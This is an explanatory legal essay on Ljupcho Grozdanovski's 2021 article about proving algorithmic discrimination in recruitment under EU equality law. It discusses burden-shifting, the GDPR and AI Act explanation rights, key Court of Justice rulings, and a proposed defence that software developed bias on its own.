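# Proving Algorithmic Discrimination in EU Law: Ljupcho Grozdanovski's 2021 Article

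## The article and the EU rules on proving discrimination

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when software that makes or prepares decisions about people disadvantages some of them because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. European Union law prohibits discrimination in recruitment whatever tool the employer uses, but a person who sues must first present some evidence of it. Ljupcho Grozdanovski (2021), in *In Search for Effectiveness and Fairness in Proving Algorithmic Discrimination*, argued that the law fails at this step. Recruitment software is often so opaque that a rejected applicant cannot get the facts she needs, and the employer defending the claim may not know them either. He wrote that such discrimination seems impossible to prove and therefore escapes EU non-discrimination law.

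The article appeared in the first 2021 issue of the *Common Market Law Review* (volume 58, pages 99 to 136). Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, had written his doctoral thesis on presumptions in EU law, according to MILAB's *In search of effectiveness and fairness in proving algorithmic discrimination* (2021), the Hungarian Artificial Intelligence National Laboratory's announcement of a seminar he gave that June. The university's repository provides the full text only on request, so an account of the argument has to rely on the abstract, Vida's (2021) report of the seminar, *In Search of Effectiveness and Fairness in Proving Algorithmic Discrimination*, Grozdanovski's later papers, and the pages of the article cited by other scholars, including Parviainen (2024) in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*.

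### Direct and indirect discrimination

The relevant rules are in three directives, which are EU laws that oblige member states to reach a set result through their own legislation. Lawyers call these three the equality directives. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) covers racial and ethnic origin, and applies to education, healthcare and housing as well as work. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment. *Directive 2006/54/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) covers sex discrimination at work.

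All three distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. The comparison can be hypothetical, so a woman may point to how the employer would have treated a man even if no actual man was in her position. Indirect discrimination involves a rule or practice that looks neutral but puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. The defence for direct sex discrimination in hiring is much narrower. Directive 2006/54 lets member states make an exception where a characteristic related to sex is a genuine and determining requirement of the job.

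In a 2025 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, Grozdanovski observed that direct discrimination is usually easier to prove than indirect discrimination, because it is sometimes evident from the facts. His example is *Feryn* (2008), in which an employer was openly reluctant to hire immigrants. The distinction between the two forms is not always obvious, though. In *Hay* (2013), a French bank gave a bonus to employees who married but not to those who entered a registered partnership. The condition did not mention sexual orientation, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, found direct discrimination because only couples of different sexes could marry in France at the time. A criterion that tracks a protected characteristic closely enough can therefore count as that characteristic, which is important for software that works by correlation.

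### Who has to prove what

Article 8 of Directive 2000/43, Article 10 of Directive 2000/78 and Article 19 of Directive 2006/54 contain the same burden-shifting rule. The rule comes from Directive 97/80, a sex discrimination directive that Directive 2006/54 replaced.

Proof has two stages. The claimant, the person who alleges discrimination, must first establish a prima facie case, meaning facts from which a court may presume that discrimination took place. If she succeeds, the burden of proof moves to the respondent, here the recruiting employer, who must then prove that there was no breach of equal treatment. If she fails, the employer has nothing to prove. According to the preamble to Directive 2000/43, the principle of equal treatment would not apply effectively without this shift.

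National courts decide how much a claimant must show for a prima facie case, and the same preamble allows national rules that let claimants establish indirect discrimination with statistics. Member states may also adopt rules of evidence more favourable to claimants. They need not apply the burden-shifting rule where the court itself investigates the facts. The rule does not apply to criminal proceedings, although a state may choose to extend it to them in sex discrimination cases.

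The rule eases the claimant's task without removing it, and it assumes she has some facts to start from. Grozdanovski calls this the assumption of knowability. The directives assume that a reasonably vigilant person will notice unfavourable treatment and be able to compare it with how others were treated. He thinks this explains why none of the directives includes a procedural right to request the relevant facts.

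### *Kelly* and *Meister*

The Court of Justice has twice had to decide whether such a right exists anyway. Patrick Kelly, a qualified teacher in Dublin, applied in December 2001 for a master's course in social work at University College Dublin, which rejected him in March 2002. He complained of sex discrimination, saying he was better qualified than the least-qualified woman who was offered a place. An equality officer concluded in 2006 that he had not made out a prima facie case. Kelly appealed and asked for the other applications the university had retained, along with their scoring sheets. The Irish High Court concluded that national law did not oblige the university to hand over unredacted documents, and asked the Court of Justice whether EU law did.

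In *Patrick Kelly v National University of Ireland* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Directive 97/80 gave Kelly no right to information about the other applicants' qualifications. However, it added that a refusal to disclose could, in some circumstances, compromise the directive's objective and make the burden-shifting rule ineffective, and that the national court must check whether this has happened. Later writers have relied heavily on this caveat. Kelly's own position on this point was not strong, because the college had offered him part of what he wanted. According to a summary by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, the Court also held that EU confidentiality rules can affect any access a claimant does obtain. The case ended in May 2012, when the High Court found that the European ruling had gone against Kelly, according to The Irish Times' *ECJ ruled against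 applicant in 10-year-old case*.

Galina Meister's case is closer to ordinary recruitment. She was a Russian systems engineer, born in 1961, whose degree Germany recognised. The company Speech Design advertised twice for an experienced software developer. She applied both times, and the company rejected her each time without an interview or an explanation. She sued for discrimination on grounds of sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked for the file of whoever got the job to show that she was the better candidate.

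In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union again held that an applicant who plausibly meets the advertised requirements has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else. But the German court could count Speech Design's refusal to give any access to information among the facts that might support a presumption of discrimination. It could also consider that the company had never invited Meister to an interview, though it did not dispute her expertise.

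So an employer's silence can count against it, alongside other circumstances. Silence does not automatically shift the burden of proof, and the national judge decides how much weight to give it.

### Where the bias comes from

In these cases, people made the selection decisions. For recruitment software, Vida reports that Grozdanovski distinguishes two sources of bias: the data that developers initially feed into the system, and the selection criteria that the system later develops through machine learning. No data set is entirely neutral, and nobody can safely predict that a system will not develop a discriminatory criterion. He therefore concludes that such a system cannot be run without bias.

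His example is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team had been working since 2014 on programs to review résumés, and that the tool rated candidates from one to five stars. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of certain women's colleges. Goodman, in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, traced this to the training data, because a system that selects résumés similar to its training examples will tend to reproduce the existing workforce. Amazon noticed the problem in 2015 and edited the tool to treat such terms as neutral. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, Amazon had given up on the tool by early 2017 because it could not be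 sure that the software would not discriminate in other ways.

The episode fits both of Grozdanovski's categories, which suggests that the boundary between them is blurry. The data was skewed, but no programmer wrote a rule against the word "women's"; the software learned it from that data. It is unclear whether a court could determine which of the two sources was responsible, but one of his proposals requires knowing this.

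The story also bears on the assumption of knowability. Dastin's sources were five people familiar with the project. An applicant with a low score could not have seen that a single word on her résumé had counted against her.

### A shortlist the applicant never sees

A hypothetical case from Grozdanovski's 2025 article helps in following the whole argument. An employer runs job applications through software, which produces a shortlist of only men. A woman who agreed to automatic processing of her résumé is rejected. She never sees the shortlist and has only a hunch that something is wrong. The employer may also have bought the software from an outside firm and not know how it ranks people.

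He places her claim under Directive 2000/78, which looks like a slip. The European Commission's *Employment Equality Directive (2000/78/EC)* page lists religion or belief, age, disability and sexual orientation as that directive's grounds, but not sex. Her claim belongs under Directive 2006/54, which expressly bans sex discrimination in selection criteria and recruitment conditions. The burden-shifting rule is the same in both directives, so the difference doesn't affect his argument.

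At the first stage, she must establish facts that suggest the employer rejected her because of her sex. She knows her own qualifications and that she was rejected. But the employer holds the shortlist and the list of applicants, and people outside the firm that built the software may be unable to see which factors it weighed.

Even the shortlist would prove little on its own. If it had eight names and half of a large pool of equally qualified applicants were women, a selection blind to sex would produce eight men about once in 256 tries. If nine in ten of those applicants were men, it would do so about 43 per cent of the time. To use the shortlist as statistical evidence, she would need to know who applied, and under *Kelly* and *Meister* she has no right to find out.

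The pattern in an all-male list is also easy to spot. Grozdanovski gives a harder case, in which a bank's credit-scoring software favours applicants from certain neighbourhoods that happen to be mostly white. A rejected borrower who obtained the list of approved loans would probably notice nothing, because she would not know whom to compare herself with.

*Meister* gives the woman in the shortlist case the only help the case law offers, and the software's opacity weakens it. If she asks the employer for information and it refuses outright, she can ask the court to weigh the refusal together with her undisputed qualifications. But the inference of discrimination depends on a refusal, and an employer that hands over the shortlist and truthfully says it doesn't know why the software picked those eight people hasn't refused anything.

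This is the failure of effectiveness, the principle of EU law that national procedure must not make it practically impossible or excessively difficult to enforce an EU right. Grozdanovski argues that claimants like her have the right but cannot use it, because they cannot feasibly obtain the evidence the rule requires. The judges in *Kelly* had already acknowledged that withheld information could have this result. Grozdanovski adds that this result becomes normal when the software is opaque.

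If she does manage to make out a prima facie case, the employer must prove that there was no breach. Showing that nobody in the company wanted to exclude women will do little to help, since neither definition of discrimination mentions intention. If the court treats the case as indirect discrimination, the employer has to justify the criterion that put women at a disadvantage, which requires knowing what the criterion was. Vida reports Grozdanovski's view that any such justification would be guesswork. If the court treats the case as direct discrimination, the employer has to show that sex played no part in the ranking, which it also cannot do without knowing the criteria used.

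On his reading, the employer also cannot argue that the software developed the bias by itself. The law treats AI systems as objects and holds the people who use them responsible for the harm. This is the failure of fairness, which for him means that neither party should bear a burden of proof that it cannot meet in practice. In his abstract, Grozdanovski calls lifting the opacity a "colossal task" for both sides, while the seminar report ties fairness mainly to the respondent.

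The employer is in a somewhat better position than the applicant. It chose the software, and it can question the supplier and run test applications, neither of which the applicant can do. The employer's difficulty also arises only if a claimant gets through the first stage, which on Grozdanovski's account she hardly ever will. As the law stands, the unfairness to employers is therefore mostly latent, but it would become a practical problem if claimants gained access to evidence. This is probably the best reason for treating the two failures together.

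### Three possible responses

According to Vida, Grozdanovski compared three possible legal responses at the seminar: presuming discrimination whenever an employer recruits by algorithm, leaving the law as it is, or having courts reinterpret existing EU law to meet the standards of a fair trial and due process.

A general presumption would solve the claimant's problem. The woman in the shortlist case would need to show only that software took part in the selection, and the employer would then have to prove that it had not discriminated. Grozdanovski rejected this as too harmful to businesses that want to use an otherwise useful technology. A stronger reason, based on his own diagnosis, is that if employers cannot see inside the software well enough to clear themselves, they would lose cases whether or not anyone had suffered discrimination. The objection is about policy, however. Directive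 2006/54 leaves member states free to adopt rules of evidence more favourable to claimants, so a national legislature could presumably try some version of the presumption without waiting for the EU to act.

Grozdanovski acknowledged that most scholars and courts preferred to leave the law alone, but he pointed to the two failures. Claimants cannot obtain the evidence, and he infers from the Court's case law that recruiters, unlike employers, have no duty to give reasons for their decisions, which adds to the problem. This contrast presumably goes back to *Danfoss*, a 1989 judgment on opaque pay systems. Respondents cannot show that the algorithm reached a discriminatory result autonomously.

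The remaining option was reinterpretation, and Grozdanovski proposed one remedy for each side. Claimants would gain a right to evidence if the equality directives were read together with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. For respondents, he proposed what can be called an autonomous-bias defence, which would let an employer show that the algorithm had developed the bias by itself.

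He said in the discussion that he favoured fairness when it conflicted with business interests. This is in slight tension with his reason for rejecting a general presumption, although fairness in his sense also protects the employer. He also conceded that there was hardly any case law. Judges would have to work out exactly what the GDPR requires of a recruiter, and what the legal consequences are if liability moves from the user of an AI system to its producer.

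## The claimant: a right to evidence drawn from data protection law

*Kelly* and *Meister* left rejected applicants without a right to information under the equality directives, so Grozdanovski looked for one in the GDPR. An employer that uses software to process job applications has to comply with both bodies of law. He argued that if courts read them together, an applicant could use whatever the employer must tell her under data protection law as evidence of discrimination.

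### From Article 22 to three duties

The central provision is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on contract or consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

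Grozdanovski derived three duties for recruiters from this, which Vida quotes from pages 123 and 124 of the article. Before the selection, the employer must tell candidates what kind of recruitment it is running and explain how the software works. After the selection, it must provide human intervention and explain the reasons for the specific decision. It must also comply with EU law, including the ban on discrimination, when it processes personal data.

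Turning an explanation into evidence takes a further step. In his 2025 paper, Grozdanovski describes explanations and evidence as statements that help someone understand how and why an event occurred, and he treats the two as equivalent for his purposes. A court may be less willing to equate them, because the explanation is the employer's own account of what it did.

The GDPR's text best supports the first duty. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller (whoever decides why and how to process the data, here the employer) to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Article 22, which is relevant to the second duty, mentions human intervention but not explanation. The right to an explanation of the decision reached appears only in the preamble, which is not binding by itself.

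The third duty rests on the general principle that processing must be lawful and fair. Under Article 5(2), a controller must be able to show that it complies with that principle. If lawful processing includes not discriminating, the employer would have to be able to show that its software did not discriminate, even if the applicant had not made out a prima facie case. That comes close to the general presumption of discrimination that Grozdanovski rejected, so a court would probably hesitate to go that far without clearer legislation.

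Philipp Hacker had already argued in the same journal, in *Teaching fairness to artificial intelligence* (2018), that victims could not prove their case without access to the data and the models. He proposed combining anti-discrimination and data protection law, using algorithmic audits and the impact assessments that the GDPR requires for risky processing. Grozdanovski focuses more on what an individual applicant can demand from a recruiter.

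The distinction between explaining a system beforehand and a decision afterwards comes from Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi. In their 2017 paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, they accepted that people must receive general information about how a system works, but denied that the GDPR grants a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Grozdanovski uses their distinction in his second duty but rejects their conclusion. His 2025 paper obscures this disagreement by presenting them as arguing that explanations under Article 22 should cover both the system and the decision.

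### What the applicant would learn

In the hypothetical shortlist case, the applicant agreed to automatic processing of her résumé, so the employer can rely on the consent exception and owes her the related safeguards. Under the first duty, she might learn that the developers trained the software on past hiring data from a sector known for preferring men. Grozdanovski suggests that this could encourage her to collect statistics on the sector, since the Court of Justice accepts statistics as grounds for presuming discrimination. But statistics for a whole sector would prove little about one employer's shortlist of eight people.

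The second duty is more useful to her because she would learn what kept her off the list. If the reason was the name of a women's college, as it was with Amazon's abandoned tool, she would probably have a prima facie case.

She still would not learn who else applied, which is what Kelly and Meister wanted to know, because the GDPR gives her access only to her own data. The joint reading therefore works well where the explanation reveals a suspicious criterion, but less well where the criterion looks innocent and only a comparison between groups would expose the discrimination.

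### When a decision is solely automated

Article 22 applies only if the decision was solely automated, and most employers would say that a person made the final choice. Grozdanovski sets out two readings of this condition. The lighter one requires only that software produced the output, so the shortlist itself would qualify. The stricter one also requires that the employer followed the output automatically. The applicant would have to prove this, and Grozdanovski says no reasonable recruiter would admit to it.

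He finds the stricter reading in the guidelines of the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that advised on EU data law until 2018. Under those guidelines, human oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Popescu Ljungholm (2026), in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making*, argues instead that any formal human participation, however perfunctory, takes a decision outside Article 22. On this view, the EU's newer AI legislation worsens the problem by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems, which gives employers a reason to add a nominal reviewer. This probably overstates the problem, since a nominal reviewer doesn't count under the guidelines, although an applicant has no way of seeing whether the reviewer was nominal.

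The Court of Justice made the condition easier to meet in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA sells scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that some of the data be erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

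The Court held that, under Article 22(1), producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges were worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would then owe OQ no information about the logic of the score, and the bank generally could not give her that information because it didn't have it.

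Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and the person scored can demand the information that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The Court did not decide whether SCHUFA could keep its scoring factors secret.

The reasoning seems to apply to recruitment too. If the software leaves an applicant off a shortlist, she may get no human attention, so for her the list is arguably the whole decision, even if managers interview the eight men carefully. *SCHUFA* falls between Grozdanovski's two readings because it requires the employer to rely heavily on the output, but not to follow it blindly, for the rule to apply. His 2025 paper cites the judgment but still treats the question as open, which seems too cautious.

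One complication is that the applicant would need some proof of how heavily the employer relied on the list, whereas in *SCHUFA* the national court had already made findings about the banks. Another is that SCHUFA was a separate company that calculated scores for its clients. An employer that runs bought software itself is probably the controller throughout, so it would owe the explanation but might not be able to give it.

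### What the explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because she was not creditworthy enough according to an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had breached the GDPR. The company supplied nothing further, but the city authority responsible for enforcement considered the information already provided sufficient. CK went back to court, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

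This time the Court interpreted Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to request meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. It held that the provision grants "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

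The ruling goes against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi and supports Grozdanovski's second duty, although the judges based the right on Article 15 and used Article 22 mainly to explain its purpose, which is to let people contest the decision. Grozdanovski reads the case as mainly about the format of explanations. This understates the ruling, because a duty to describe the procedure actually applied governs what an explanation must contain. CK's experience also shows why an explanation is weaker than evidence. The score she received contradicted the one that had lost her the contract, and the Court held that the company must explain how it had arrived at the latter.

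An explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome could be very useful in a discrimination claim. If an applicant would have been shortlisted without the word "women's" on her résumé, she has something close to proof that her sex made the difference. However, the employer may get to choose which changes to report. Changing the entry for sex would not change the result if the software never received that entry and relied on colleges or career breaks instead.

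The Court also held that a controller must explain its processing even when the processing is complex. This closes a gap left by *Meister*. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, an employer that truthfully says it does not know why the software produced a decision is in breach of the GDPR if the decision was solely automated, and a national court could presumably weigh that breach among the facts that suggest discrimination. This may be the joint reading's greatest benefit to claimants, but it remains an inference, because both judgments concern credit and Grozdanovski noted in 2025 that there was no case law on using Article 22 to support a prima facie case.

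Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, had invoked trade secrecy. The Court ruled that if a controller considers information protected, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law excluded access as a rule where it would compromise a business or trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR.

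The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which could help with the problem of comparison. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to produce a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, to check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not order this, but a judge weighing such a request may see comparative data that the applicant herself cannot demand.

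These proceedings are slow. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023. CK won her first judgment in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it in 2025. Popescu Ljungholm points out that both rulings help only people with the resources, knowledge and stamina to litigate. Where national law sets a short deadline for discrimination claims, an applicant might miss it while waiting for the explanation.

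### Article 86 of the AI Act

By 2025 Grozdanovski had changed his mind about which provision claimants should use. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, lists recruitment among the high-risk uses in its Annex III. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can obtain an explanation from the deployer, the Act's term for whoever uses the AI system, if the decision was based on the output of a high-risk system. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Grozdanovski concluded that, for high-risk systems, reading Article 22 of the GDPR together with the equality directives no longer has priority.

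He considers Article 86 the easier route because the decision need not be solely automated and the employer has to explain only its own conduct. The employer would presumably have to say why it used the software, what the software produced, whether it thought the output was reliable and why it followed it. A recruiter can answer these questions even if nobody can explain how the software ranked people.

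However, the answers may reveal much less. An employer could honestly reply that it believed the list reflected skills and experience, and the applicant would still not know whether her sex had played a part. The explanation required by *Dun & Bradstreet* is more likely to contain a usable fact because it concerns the procedure the controller actually applied. Article 86 also imposes no duty on a firm that only built the software.

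Grozdanovski's own reservation is about the effect a decision must have for Article 86 to apply. The effect must be legal or similarly significant, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. If this requires her to first prove an effect on her right to equal treatment, she needs the evidence before she can ask for it. With that evidence, she could already sue under the equality directives and would not need Article 86.

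Grozdanovski illustrates the difficulty with a woman returning to work after several years raising children. If a recruiter presses her about the gap in her career, she can cite the questioning along with statistics about women who take such breaks, but she has nothing to cite if software rejects her before the interview.

He suggests that courts could deal with this by presuming a significant effect whenever someone uses a high-risk system, though he fears a flood of requests. They could instead require proof, but that would reserve the right for people whose harm is already visible. The wording seems to favour the applicant, since it refers to an impact she considers harmful rather than one she has proved. The GDPR's preamble also treats automated rejection in online recruitment as a significant effect in itself. On that view, she would still need to find out that the employer had used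 a high-risk system, but she would have to show only that it rejected her on the basis of the system's output, which is far less than showing discrimination.

Article 86(3) is a bigger problem for his preference, because under it Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation elsewhere. Grozdanovski acknowledges that, on a surface reading, this gives the GDPR priority. Arguing from the litigant's perspective, he expects her to choose the more accessible route, but under Article 86(3) she has no such choice. Since *Dun & Bradstreet*, it has been clear that the GDPR provides an explanation of solely automated decisions, so Article 86 probably gives way in those cases and governs the ones in which a person played a real part. Together, the two provisions would cover most recruitment by software. An applicant who can't tell which kind of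 decision she received would be wise to cite both in the same letter.

### Court-ordered disclosure

Either right gives the applicant only a statement written by the employer. Article 3 of the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew, would have let her ask a court to order disclosure of the underlying evidence about a high-risk system. She would have had to ask the defendant first and present enough facts to make a claim for damages plausible. If the employer refused, the refusal could have supported a presumption that it was at fault.

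Grozdanovski imagined a claimant using the two instruments in sequence. A woman rejected for a job by a local administration would first use Article 86 to learn how far the recruiter had followed the software. She would then ask the administration how it had applied the instructions for use and assessed the system's impact on fundamental rights. If it refused to answer, she would go to court.

This would have been a real but limited gain. She would still have had to present plausible facts first, much as under the equality directives. Liability also depended on fault, meaning a breach of a duty of care, so the records would have shown whether the employer had used the system properly, but not necessarily whether the system had put women at a disadvantage.

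### The law in December 2026

Recruiters were due to come under the AI Act's high-risk rules on 2 August 2026. A few days before, the EU postponed those rules with the "Digital Omnibus on AI", formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. The rules for systems listed in Annex III, including recruitment software, will now apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

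It is unclear whether Article 86 is also postponed. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new dates concern Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, of the AI Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so formally Article 86 already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies recruitment software as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions.

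An applicant could argue that Annex III already lists recruitment and that the legislature chose not to postpone Article 86. An employer could reply that no recruitment system is legally high-risk until the classification rule applies. The employer probably has the better argument, so an applicant may be unable to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

The GDPR is therefore the safer route for now. Grozdanovski recommended it in 2021 but moved away from it in 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. The regulation's title lists the three acts it amends, and the GDPR is not one of them. The Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a separate bill in November 2025.

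The new regulation also affects data protection by allowing more organisations, including deployers of high-risk systems, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An employer that tests its recruitment software this way may then hold the comparison between groups that a claimant needs and cannot make herself.

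## The employer: a defence that the algorithm developed the bias itself

The explanation that the GDPR requires may give a rejected applicant a prima facie case, which the employer then has to rebut. Grozdanovski's second proposal would give the employer a new way to do so, by proving that the software developed the discriminatory criterion on its own. The employer would then escape liability, and the claim would move to the software's producer.

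### The argument for the defence

Vida reports that Grozdanovski wanted to revise the "historically irrefutable notion of human agency", which treats the output of an AI system, like that of a calculator, as the act of whoever uses it. The law presumes that a person is behind every act of discrimination, and Grozdanovski would let respondents rebut that presumption.

The presumption caused no problems when people read the applications, because someone in the company had made the choice. That is less certain when software reads them. In an account of the article, the University of Liège describes Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool as the "perpetrator" of sex discrimination and quotes Grozdanovski as saying that such cases raise problems of proof that do not arise where human agency is "beyond doubt".

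The best argument for the defence is one that Grozdanovski makes on behalf of claimants. His 2025 article quotes a maxim of the evidence scholars Edward Cheng and Michael Pardo, that "in the law of evidence 'ought' implies 'can'". A rule should demand only evidence that a party can produce, and the same should hold for respondents. The burden of proof moves to the employer because an employer normally knows why it rejected a candidate. If it bought software whose criteria it cannot see, it has to justify a distinction that it did not choose, might have forbidden and cannot identify. The producer is better placed to prevent the next case because it selected the training data and can correct the software for every customer at once.

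Raphaële Xenidis, a legal scholar at Sciences Po in Paris, agrees with part of this diagnosis. In her lecture slides *When computers say no*, Xenidis (2024) notes that respondents may have difficulty rebutting a prima facie case when the algorithm is a black box. But she also quotes *Danfoss*, in which the pay system was so obscure that women could show only a difference in average pay, and the Court of Justice therefore required the employer to prove that the system did not discriminate. On that reasoning, whoever runs an opaque system bears the risk of not being able to explain it. An employer that bought its software can reply that Danfoss could have made its own pay system transparent, whereas a buyer cannot open up someone else's product, but the employer could have bought a different product.

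### Which biases are autonomous?

Suppose the woman in the shortlist case learns that the software marked her down for attending a women's college. To use the defence, the employer would have to prove that nobody programmed the software to favour men and that the criterion emerged during training. Whether the defence should then succeed depends on the training data.

If the producer trained the software on the employer's hiring records and these favoured men, the employer supplied the bias and the defence ought to fail. If the producer used other companies' records, the employer contributed nothing, and there is a strong case for making the producer pay. Even then, the software did not really develop the bias by itself, because the bias came from data that the producer selected. Strictly, the software developed the bias by itself only if it learned to penalise the college from balanced data.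 But in that case the producer did not choose the criterion either, so it could use the employer's argument that nobody should answer for a result they did not choose.

Grozdanovski could avoid this difficulty by arguing that producers should be liable without fault because they control the design. The defence would then depend on who had control, and it would hardly matter whether the software acted autonomously. The defence has another limit when the employer built the software itself, as Amazon did. If it had succeeded, Amazon would have been liable as producer instead of as employer.

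### Liability without fault

A more basic obstacle to this defence is that discrimination requires no intent, and the Court of Justice has refused to make an employer's liability depend on fault.

The leading case is *Dekker v Stichting Vormingscentrum Voor Jong Volwassenen* (1990). Ms Dekker applied to be an instructor at a training centre for young adults and told the selection committee that she was three months pregnant. The committee still recommended her as the most suitable candidate, according to *Case C-177/88 Dekker*, a summary in an Estonian human rights guide on inimoigustegiid.ee. The board turned her down because nobody would reimburse the benefits it would have to pay her. The Court found direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy, and rejected the financial loss as a justification. It added that if a member state uses civil liability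 as the sanction, any breach makes the employer fully liable, whatever exemptions national law provides.

Public authorities had written the rules that made hiring her expensive, which treated absence for pregnancy like absence for illness. The training centre had no part in writing them, but that did not help its defence. An employer that blames its software for a criterion is making a rather similar argument.

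In *Nils Draehmpaehl v Urania Immobilienservice OHG* (1997), the Court applied the same principle to a German law that made compensation conditional on fault. Urania had advertised for an "experienced female assistant" and never answered Draehmpaehl's application. The German government argued that fault was easy to prove because it included negligence. The Court replied that the directive then in force, a predecessor of Directive 2006/54, did not make compensation conditional on fault, even if fault was easy to prove.

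Grozdanovski's best answer would be that his defence concerns attribution rather than fault. Nobody doubted that the training centre and Urania had turned the applicants away themselves, whereas an employer using his defence would deny that the discriminatory act was its own. The distinction is real but fits recruitment poorly. The software ranked the candidates, but the employer then declined to interview the woman, and it is hard to see the refusal she is complaining about as anyone else's act. A court would therefore probably treat the defence as an exemption of the kind that *Dekker* excludes. If so, national courts could not adopt it unless the Court of Justice departed from its case law or the legislature amended the directives.

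Another difficulty is that the defence partly responds to the burden of justifying the criterion, but some cases do not allow any justification. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) challenged the consensus that algorithmic bias is mainly a matter of indirect discrimination, arguing that some biases in frequently used algorithms might be direct discrimination. Employers could not then defend such biases as proportionate, according to *Reuben Binns*, the UT Austin iSchool's notice for a talk on this work. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for challenging inherently discriminatory algorithms.

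Treating applicants less favourably because they attended a women's college could well be direct discrimination, since attendance, like pregnancy in *Dekker*, is a reason that applies to only one sex. If a court agreed, no aim could justify the treatment outside narrow exceptions, so the employer would not have to guess at a legitimate one. This would remove the unfairness Grozdanovski describes but leave the employer worse off.

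Grozdanovski's complaint about guesswork is stronger if the software penalised career breaks, which men also take, but less often than women. This would normally be indirect discrimination, and the employer could try to justify the criterion if it knew what the criterion was. But if the applicant built her case on an explanation under the GDPR, the employer wrote that explanation and knows at least as much as she does. The employer has to guess mainly when she relies on statistics alone. If Grozdanovski's first proposal worked, it would therefore remove much of the need for his second.

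### Who would compensate the applicant

Grozdanovski's later analysis suggests that if liability moved to the producer, the applicant might have nobody to sue. The obvious route is the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, which makes producers liable for harm from defective products, including software. But Grozdanovski concluded in 2025 that discrimination alone is not "damage" under that directive. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. An applicant who became ill after a discriminatory rejection might therefore recover compensation for the illness, but not for being denied the job.

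He also excludes the directive because he reads it as applying to the non-professional use of products. This reason is less convincing, because the exclusions for professional use that he describes concern the damaged property or data, not how the customer used the defective product.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive could have made producers liable, but only if they were at fault. A producer whose software developed a bias that nobody could have predicted might well have met its duty of care. The other routes are national liability law and persuading a court to apply the equality directives to a firm that never dealt with the applicant. Xenidis lists how to divide liability between providers and users as one of the remaining problems.

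If neither the employer nor the producer were liable, the result would conflict with *Draehmpaehl*, in which the Court required that compensation guarantee real and effective protection and deter the employer. The defence could also weaken employers' incentive to test software before using it, because an employer that found a bias and used the software anyway could hardly blame the algorithm.

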